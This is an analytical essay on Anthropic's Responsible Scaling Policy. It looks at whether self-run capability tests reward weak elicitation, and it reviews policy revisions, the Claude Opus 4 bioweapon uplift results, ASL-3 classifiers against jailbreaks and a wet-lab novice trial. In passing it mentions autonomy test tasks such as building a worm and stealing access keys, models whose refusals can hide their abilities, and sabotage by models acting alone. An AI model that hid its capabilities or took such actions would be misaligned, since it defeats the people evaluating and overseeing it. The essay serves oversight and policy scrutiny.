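# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the incentive to under-test AI models

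## The 2023 policy and why it could reward weak testing

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, uses to manage the risk that one of its models could help cause a catastrophe. The first version took effect on September 19, 2023, and Anthropic has revised it several times since. The policy requires tighter security and stricter controls on a model's use as its abilities become more dangerous.

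Under such a policy, Anthropic is mainly responsible for testing what its models can do, and it also has to pay for the precautions when the results are concerning. Critics worry that this gives the company a reason to test weakly, interpret unclear results in its own favour, or move the threshold for stronger safeguards.

### What Anthropic promised

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) credited the policy's framework to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has since become METR. A week later, the nonprofit published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR wanted every RSP to cover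 limits, protections, early-warning tests, the developer's response when a model passes a limit, and accountability to outsiders.

People in the field call such promises if-then commitments: if a model has a given dangerous capability, then given safeguards must be in place. They appealed to METR because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on the condition. Development would continue until the evidence appeared, as people who thought the worry premature wanted, and would then halt, as people who expected catastrophe wanted. METR added a proviso, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and much of the later argument depends on it.

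Anthropic sorted its commitments into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous ability but are too unreliable to be much practical use to an attacker. A model belongs at ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

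Each level had two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. At ASL-3 they had to be strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures governed how the model was used. At ASL-3 they included a test in which world-class experts spent many dozens of hours trying to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and every attempt had to fail. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

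Anthropic's most demanding promise was to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to protect them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

### The incentive argument

Anthropic expected the threat of a pause to push it toward better safety work. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company argued that its policy "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", since solving them unlocks further scaling, and it hoped that rivals would join a "race to the top". But under such a rule, a company can also unlock further scaling by obtaining a test result that leaves the model below the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. This usually takes less work than building the safeguards.

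The 2023 policy could reward weak testing because the company both runs the tests and judges the results. A positive result obliges it to spend heavily on safeguards and perhaps to stop training while competitors continue, whereas a negative result adds no new obligations. Any choice that makes a positive result less likely therefore saves money, at least until something goes wrong, and the saving can influence testing even if nobody cheats. In a 2024 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic argued that the chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to deploy because holding back might endanger the company. A reply disputed the critic's reading of the policy, saying that the chief executive only approves or rejects a report that argues a model is below the threshold. Even so, a rejection would stop the company from launching the model.

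Such pressure can act in three separate places.

A model's test score depends partly on how hard the company tests. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example with extra training, better prompts, software tools or repeated attempts. It takes staff time and computing power, and is meant to raise the score. A team that stops early reports a score that is accurate for the tests it ran but understates the model's full ability.

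Pressure can also affect how the company interprets unclear results. Under version 1.0, if a model tested positive before the safeguards were in place, Anthropic would pause training and analyse whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it decided so, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. Tests do give false alarms, and METR listed constant false alarms among the ways an RSP could go wrong. But the people judging whether an alarm was false worked for the company that would lose out if it was real.

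Finally, Anthropic's board could change the policy, including its thresholds, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The misuse threshold could also shift without an amendment, because Anthropic defined it relative to what people could already do without AI. If dangerous information spread more widely, a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline so that a reckless competitor could not weaken the standard.

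In a hypothetical example, a new model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold, in which case it would need safeguards that cost 10 units. The company can run a thorough test, which catches 90% of models over the threshold, or a quick one, which catches 30%. Neither test gives false alarms, and both are free.

Suppose the company must add safeguards only when a test shows danger. The thorough test comes back positive with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the expected cost is 2.7 units. The quick test comes back positive with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected cost is 0.9 units. The quick test saves the company 1.8 units, but it raises the chance of ending up with a dangerous model and no safeguards from 3% to 21%.

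Now suppose the company must put safeguards in place unless it has ruled danger out, meaning that it has made a good enough case that the model is below the threshold. If a quick test is not enough to rule danger out, a company that runs only that test pays the full 10 units whatever the result. The thorough test still costs 2.7 units, because the company does not have to pay for safeguards if the result is clean.

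| Rule (expected cost of safeguards, in units) | Thorough test | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards due only if a test shows danger | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Safeguards due unless danger is ruled out, and a quick test does not count | 2.7 | 10 |
| Safeguards due unless danger is ruled out, but a quick test is good enough | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The incentive reverses only if someone refuses to accept the quick test. If the company decides what counts as ruling out a dangerous capability, and sets a lenient standard, the original incentive returns, but it now affects how the company interprets its results rather than how hard it tests.

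The example leaves out the company's own stake in avoiding disaster. If an unprotected dangerous model would cost the company H units in lawsuits, lost customers or remorse, then under the show-danger rule the thorough test costs 2.7 + 0.03H in total and the quick test costs 0.9 + 0.21H. The thorough test is cheaper when H exceeds 10, the price of the safeguards. A company that takes catastrophe seriously may well set H far higher. But much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people, and a company under pressure to launch may discount an uncertain, distant loss.

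### The testing rules in version 1.0

Anthropic's 2023 policy required safeguards only once a test indicated that a model was dangerous. The company tried to compensate for this by testing often and designing the tests to trigger early.

Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so a more efficient training method counts as if the company had used more chips. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and new tools after the main training.

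As a safety buffer, Anthropic aimed to set its tests to raise the alarm early, at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Using invented figures again, suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the alarm is set for 100. A model tested at 99 units passes. The next test, at 396 units, raises the alarm while the model is still short of 600.

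The gap between the fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer can absorb a missed capability. Suppose weak elicitation makes every model look as if it had half its real effective compute. A model at 198 units then looks like one at 99 and passes. The next compute-based test comes at 792 units, well past the danger point, unless a three-monthly test happens to fall in between. In the worst case, the buffer covers elicitation that understates a model's effective compute by a factor of at most 1.5 (six divided by four). This assumes that the company knows where the danger point is.

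Version 1.0 also had rules on elicitation. Anthropic committed to testing with close to its best techniques, reasoning that someone who stole the model would use whatever worked. Testers had to avoid mistaking a model's refusal to do a dangerous task for an inability to do it. In the autonomy tests, the model had up to ten attempts at each task and passed the task if it succeeded once. Passing half of the tasks triggered a warning. The five placeholder tasks included building a simple computer worm and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal access keys. Each attempt had a budget of roughly $1,000, about the price of eight hours of an expert's time, and a person had to read the transcripts to see whether the model or the tester was responsible for a failure.

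No such pass mark existed yet for biological and other weapons. Anthropic was still working out with outside experts which capabilities mattered, and it acknowledged disagreement about "every layer" of the problem. Misuse testing therefore left far more room for judgement than autonomy testing did.

Anthropic did plan for finding out that it had under-tested a model. If a model already in use turned out to be able to pass the tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks, and write a post-mortem if it found an emergency. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would seldom have to withdraw the model. This is a rather mild deterrent to under-testing, and it works only if somebody goes back and tests the model harder.

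### Objections and replies

The early critics pressed two points: who should have to prove what, and how much a test can prove at all.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right*, posted under his forum name (evhub, 2023). A commenter there, aaguirre, supported the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in large-scale AI training. aaguirre argued that a company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling, which pushes it not to pause and to resume quickly if it does. aaguirre wanted developers to have to show outside bodies that scaling is safe before they proceed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post went further, arguing that passing every test anyone had thought of is not enough. In this commenter's view, developers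 would also need strong evidence against the problems nobody had thought of, and should pause if they could not supply it.

METR partly conceded the point. In October 2023 it edited its proposal to state that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, and it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months promoting RSPs, took a similar position. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he explained that he would have preferred a worldwide pause if everyone had shared his views, but he saw RSPs as a compromise that people with very different fears could accept. People can agree that certain test results would justify a pause without agreeing that nothing else would. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. He later described the policy's pressures from inside the company.

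This is a fair defence of having an RSP in 2023 rather than nothing. But it doesn't answer the incentive argument, because under a voluntary first step the company still evaluates its own models.

The defenders were more confident about the tests themselves. Hubinger argued that developers could reliably measure dangerous capabilities with fine-tuning and careful engineering, although nobody yet knew how to test whether a model would choose to do harm. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano gave a probability of "well over 90%" that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though he called the tests extremely rough.

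The AI researcher David Krueger disagreed strongly with Hubinger. He pointed out that new elicitation methods arrive often and without warning, and gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. A model combined with tools and other software may also do much more than the model alone. Hubinger granted that his original claim was "probably" too strong. But he thought the problem was manageable, because such gains had been small compared with the gains from scaling, and a company could limit its strongest models to settings where it could also test the surrounding software.

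Later evidence supported Krueger on the size of the gains. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of memory bug. Another team gave the model better supporting software, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. From cases like this, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. They also doubt the safety buffer, since the warning signs might appear at the same time as the danger, or so shortly before it that the next scheduled test comes too late.

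Barnett and Thiergart allowed one exception in principle. To judge the risk of misuse, testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they may have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training. Testers would lose those advantages if someone stole the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that the tests of 2024 fell short of this standard anyway. METR (2024) similarly acknowledged, in describing its own protocol for testing autonomy, that much stronger capabilities might emerge under different circumstances, and offered the protocol only as "a conservative early warning".

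A formal model shows why errors of this sort lean one way. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, take the estimate of a model's danger to be the highest level that any test has detected. If tests above the model's true level always come back negative, the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is then

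1 − exp(−S),

where S is the sensitivity of the tests, added up over the range between the threshold and the model's true level. A model only just over the line leaves a narrow range, hence a small S and a good chance of a miss. The formula also gives some idea of what good testing costs. The quick test in the invented example, with its 30% detection rate, corresponds to an S of about 0.36, and the thorough one, at 90%, to about 2.3, more than six times as much. Bova and colleagues add that, because all such testing is voluntary, competition could discourage developers from adopting strong methods.

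By the end of this exchange, critics and defenders agreed more about oversight than about anything else. Hubinger wanted evidence that developers would not deliberately weaken their capability tests, and suggested a commitment to use an external auditor. Christiano wanted effective independent oversight of changes to the policy. Their requests are more telling because both men had helped shape the RSP. Version 1.0 mentioned external audits of safety measures only in its tentative sketch of ASL-4, and at the levels that applied in 2023, nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to reject a test as too quick.

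### What went wrong in the first year

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of the policy and disclosed how well it had followed that version. The entry on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) lists four shortfalls.

The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, namely chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N sampling, in which testers let a model answer several times and count its best attempt. In one domain, which it did not name, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts.

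Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It had spent the three extra days improving its elicitation, it considered the new autonomy tasks a more accurate measure than the old ones, and it thought substantial under-elicitation was unlikely. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company's methods still showed that its models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds". Anthropic began to track elicitation gaps systematically, and the new policy lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

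The delay hardly matters, and if anything it counts against the incentive argument, since the company missed a deadline in order to test harder. The missing techniques are more serious. By late 2023 Krueger was already using chain-of-thought as his usual example of a method that testers must not overlook, and version 1.0 required the best techniques Anthropic knew of. Leaving such methods out tends to make a model look weaker than it is. The buffer was supposed to allow for such errors, but in one domain nobody had established that it existed. The reassurance is also partly circular, because the distance from the thresholds was measured using a set of tests that included the weak ones. That distance may well have been large enough in 2024 to make the gaps harmless, but Anthropic's list includes no scores from before and after adding the missing techniques.

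The episode is weak evidence of motive. Best-of-N and chain-of-thought cost little to add, so leaving them out looks more like haste or poor bookkeeping than a plan to save money, and a company bent on hiding weak tests would hardly have published a list of them. But the incentive argument doesn't depend on intent. A team with no wish to cheat could make the same omissions if it faces consequences for positive results but none for gaps in its elicitation.

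## October 2024 to May 2025: new testing rules and the ASL-3 activation

Before version 2.0 of its policy took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards only once a test indicated danger. Under the new version, it had to do so unless it could make the case that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic kept the same testing rules in version 2.1 (March 31, 2025) and version 2.2 (May 14, 2025). It applied them to Claude Opus 4, which it launched on May 22, 2025 as its first model under ASL-3.

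### The assessment procedure

Testing starts with a preliminary check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through a full assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model counts as notably more capable if its results on automated tests in risky fields correspond to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, can order a full assessment in other cases. Otherwise the model needs no further testing.

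A full assessment has four parts, and Anthropic aims to finish it within about a month:

- **Threat models.** Staff map the most likely and most harmful combinations of attacker, method and damage, and argue that they have left out nothing that carries substantial risk.
- **Evaluations.** They run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score reflects the model rather than a badly designed test.
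- **Elicitation.** They show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results. An attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its restrictions), so they test versions without safety training.
- **Forecasts.** They estimate informally how far scores will rise before the next full round.

Staff then write a Capability Report arguing that the threshold is far enough away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to accept the argument. If they want to go ahead, they first share the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

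If the argument fails, Anthropic treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold. It applies the ASL-3 safeguards and checks that the model does not need ASL-4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company can use interim measures that give the same assurance. If it can't, it must withdraw the model or, if the gap is in security, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard is in place.

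In the earlier numerical example, a rule like this removes the incentive to skimp on tests, but only if somebody refuses to accept a weak test. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, the two people with the power to refuse both worked for Anthropic. The company promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

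### Looser rules or better tests?

In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It explained in the changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation. It replaced them with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers, because it thought the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

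The board also stopped approving specific tests in advance. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often for advance approval, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious.

Critics said Anthropic had loosened its policy by replacing precise thresholds and measures with descriptions of its aims, and was asking the public to trust it with the details. The risk-management group SaferAI later made a similar complaint about the whole industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word.

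Anthropic's explanation for the longer interval fits its first-year record, in which one round of tests ran late because staff were improving their elicitation. The new rules also gave Anthropic a better reason to test well, but they left outsiders with fewer ways to check whether it had. Outsiders can check a three-month deadline if they know the dates, but they can't judge whether evidence is "strong" without access to the tests.

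Version 2.0 did change one threshold. In 2023, early signs that a model could copy itself and operate without human help were enough to require ASL-3. Version 2.0 replaced this with a checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led only to more testing and preparation, because Anthropic said it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3. The change had some practical importance by May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 passed one of the checkpoint's two tests. It succeeded at a data-cleaning task in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), above the 20% cut-off. In the other test, it solved an average of 16.6 of 42 software problems, less than the required half.

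### Testing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, distinguished rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. Anthropic concentrated on ruling danger out, and judged that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3. The relevant ASL-3 threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

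The testing had some protection against weak elicitation. Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and gave the decision-makers the highest score any version achieved. A separate internal team criticised the report before the decision.

The main biology test measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

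Such a trial measures "uplift", the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. In its threat analysis, Anthropic put the acceptable limit at 2.8× and judged that an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would create significant additional risk.

The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53×. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model launched on the same day, averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70×. The uplift for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been 1.53×. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

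Claude Opus 4 was therefore within the limit Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out CBRN-3. The statistics support that caution, because both averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If the control group's true average were 22% rather than 25%, the uplift would be 63 ÷ 22, or about 2.9×, which is over the limit. The trial was also poorly suited to showing that a model was dangerous, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4×.

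The other biology tests for ASL-3 gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
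| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Complete, working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain steps of acquiring a bioweapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some of the tests in the table were not very informative by then, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the image questions and Anthropic considered the human grading of the knowledge questions unreliable.

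Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on the British and American government AI institutes. A US nuclear security agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

The decision on Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to defend than the one on Claude Opus 4. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's criteria called for additional evaluation. Anthropic released it under ASL-2, noting that it was below the rule-in cut-off, although the test under the policy is whether the company can rule danger out. Other evidence was reassuring, since the uplift was low and Deloitte found the model similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the planning trial had used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. The company planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome. It may well have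 been right about the model, but it chose the standard with fewer safeguards on an unclear result, before it had finished testing.

### What the ASL-3 safeguards covered

The new restrictions on use were narrow. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous material. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defences and would let an attacker get help throughout a long project. It did not try to block every fact that is already easy to find.

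Slower monitoring systems looked for attacks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new jailbreak. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research.

To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. Two people had to approve access to the weights. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing files as large as the weights would take long enough for someone to notice.

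### Is the activation a counterexample?

Anthropic activated ASL-3 and described this as erring on the side of caution. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards could have cited the 2.53× result to declare the model acceptable.

Several observers gave Anthropic credit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude 4 You* that if a model might need ASL-3 protections soon, it needs them now. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized other aspects of the launch but granted that the company was adding substantial protections without being sure it needed them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky called resistance to jailbreaks a partial success for the policy and described its effect on security as mixed.

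Activating ASL-3 meant running classifiers that sometimes blocked harmless requests and needed extra computing power, which Anthropic called "moderate". In its policy, Anthropic also estimated that ASL-3 security would require 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks.

However, Anthropic had already incurred much of that cost. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to give its next frontier model the stronger protections whether or not tests showed that they were necessary. By the time the results for Claude Opus 4 came in, concluding that the model didn't need the protections would have saved little more than the cost of running them. In the earlier numerical example, cutting the cost of safeguards from 10 units to 1 reduces the gain from weak testing from 1.8 units to 0.18.

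Activating the ASL-3 safeguards also let Anthropic launch Claude Opus 4 without waiting to determine whether the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic observed that this takes longer the closer a model is to a threshold. The company reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below CBRN-3.

A defender of the policy can reply that an if-then commitment is supposed to produce early preparation. Anthropic built the safeguards because it expected its own rule to require them, and nobody outside could have forced it to. This is good evidence that the policy influenced spending, but weaker evidence about its effect on testing, because the company never had to choose between an honest result and avoiding a long delay.

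That choice would have been much starker at CBRN-4, the threshold for substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet specified. It said it could confidently rule out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4, but the tests behind this conclusion had softer criteria than the ASL-3 tests.

One test consisted of creative biology questions and had no clear pass mark. Anthropic treated a score for Claude Opus 4 similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence of safety, and the two models scored 0.45 and 0.41. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.81. Anthropic preferred the lower average because it reasoned that an attacker could not tell which answers were correct. On four of six computational biology tasks, all models scored clearly below the lower cut-off.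 On the other two, many answers exceeded it, though some of the high scores came from looking up published work. One expert also questioned Claude Opus 4 for two days and found little improvement over Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These results suggest that Claude Opus 4 was still some way from the CBRN-4 threshold. But interpreting them depended much more on the company's judgement than interpreting the planning trial did, and an unfavourable judgement at this threshold would have burdened the company far more.

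### Changes to the policy before the launch

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Since October 2024, the standard had covered most risks from the company's own staff and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, so the standard no longer covered risks from ordinary employees with those permissions, however limited their skills.

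Anthropic argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but a single leak could give many people access to an unguarded model. The timing also suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet the older wording by launch day, though its explanation doesn't confirm this. Some of its controls, such as the two-person rule, work against insiders, and it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

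Obsolete mainly accused Anthropic of breaking its 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, before training any ASL-3 model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the warning tests were still missing.

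Anthropic first weakened and then dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. In version 2.0, it committed only to adding the ASL-4 capability thresholds and assessing a model against them before deploying it under ASL-3. The changelog did not mention that this was weaker than the 2023 wording. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a CBRN-4 threshold and split its threshold for automated AI research into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. It said in the changelog that it was dropping the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic announced the new promise on its public updates page without saying there that it had dropped the old one.

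| Change | Version and date | In the changelog? | On the public updates page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessments every six months instead of three | 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker promise about defining ASL-4 | 2.0, October 15, 2024 | No | No |
| Promise to define the next level's tests dropped | 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Yes | Only its replacement |
| More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Yes | Yes |

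The word "quietly" in Obsolete's headline is therefore fair for the ASL-4 promise but not for the insider exclusion, which Anthropic announced in both places. Anthropic's defence is also partly correct, since it had a CBRN-4 threshold and tested Claude Opus 4 against it. But it gave up a safeguard against biased testing, because a company that writes its warning tests before it has a model near the threshold does not yet know which pass mark would be convenient. Under the older promise, the creative biology test might have had a pass mark, which it lacked.

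### How outside raters scored the policy

In a SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first, but with only 34%, against a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, a criterion on which the median was zero. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they were prepared to accept.

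Those scores measure written commitments and are weak evidence of how well a company tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published a full safety report on launch day, while Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing reports.

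## Late 2025 to February 2026: pressure at the higher thresholds and the rewritten policy

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it still did not know whether the model had reached CBRN-3. It called this problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high either.

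Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the overall risk assessments that version 3.0 requires, gives three reasons for the uncertainty. Anthropic did not know how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. And Anthropic tested its models only on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

Anthropic did not repeat the bioweapons planning trial or Deloitte's three-day questioning for Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, and instead reported the May 2025 results for Claude Opus 4. It now reserved the costly uplift trials for weaker models that might need only ASL-2. This makes sense if the trials are meant to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3, because the strongest models get ASL-3 anyway, but it left Anthropic with little new evidence about how much its best model would help a novice.

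### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A more realistic test is to watch novices try the work in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

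Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but that was not statistically significant either.

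Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference, but a very large benefit is unlikely. These figures aren't comparable with the 2.8× limit in Anthropic's planning trial, which measured the quality of written plans.

The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%, which roughly triples the odds. Far fewer people succeeded than they expected, so the chance of detecting a tripling fell to about 73%, and the chance of detecting a doubling was only 36%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary of its own trial, says that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The trial was little better at detecting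 a doubling of the odds than the quick test in the earlier numerical example, although nobody had skimped on it.

Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results, but didn't name it. It may well be the study by Hong and colleagues, though this isn't established. They thanked four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations, and one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which Anthropic belongs. However, they also thanked staff at five other AI companies, and six days after they published, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky described the results of a large randomized trial as still forthcoming.

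Such trials are too slow to guide individual releases. One of the study's senior authors described its lessons in METR (2026). The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and planning its launch, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The author proposed running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests, and urged companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

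### Judging Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic had a similar problem with AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could take over the whole job of one of the company's entry-level researchers. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, it supplemented its software and research tests with a survey of staff who used the model. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold, but promised to write a sabotage risk report for every more capable frontier model. Each report would be an argument that the model is unlikely to take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, and would have to meet the standard for models at AI R&D-4. Anthropic explained that it did not want to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do.

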